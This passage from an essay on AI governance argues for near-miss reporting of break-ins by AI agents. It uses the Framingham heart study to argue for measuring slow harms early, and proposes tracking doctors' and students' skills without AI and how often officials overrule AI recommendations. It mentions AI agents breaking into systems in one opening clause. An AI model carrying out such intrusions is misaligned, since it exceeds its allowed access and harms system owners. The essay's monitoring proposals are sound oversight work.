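For break-ins by AI agents, which existing law nearly covers, the most useful of these tools is probably the reporting of near misses.

People can recognize slow harms sooner if somebody starts measuring before anyone complains. In 1948 researchers began to follow 5,209 residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to find out why people developed heart disease. They recorded blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking without knowing which mattered. By 1961 they could show that people with high blood pressure or cholesterol were more likely to develop heart disease, and their work made "risk factor" a common term. The finding took thirteen years of records, so a later start would have delayed it.

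Hospitals could track doctors' skills by having them work without AI on a random sample of days and recording the results. Schools could give some tests without AI every year. Both measures are inexpensive, and neither requires anyone to accept that AI is doing damage. Researchers could also start tracking any gradual loss of human influence now, because a measure that begins in 2036 can't show what institutions were like in 2026. They could start with several rough measures, such as how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation, and drop the ones that turn out to be useless.
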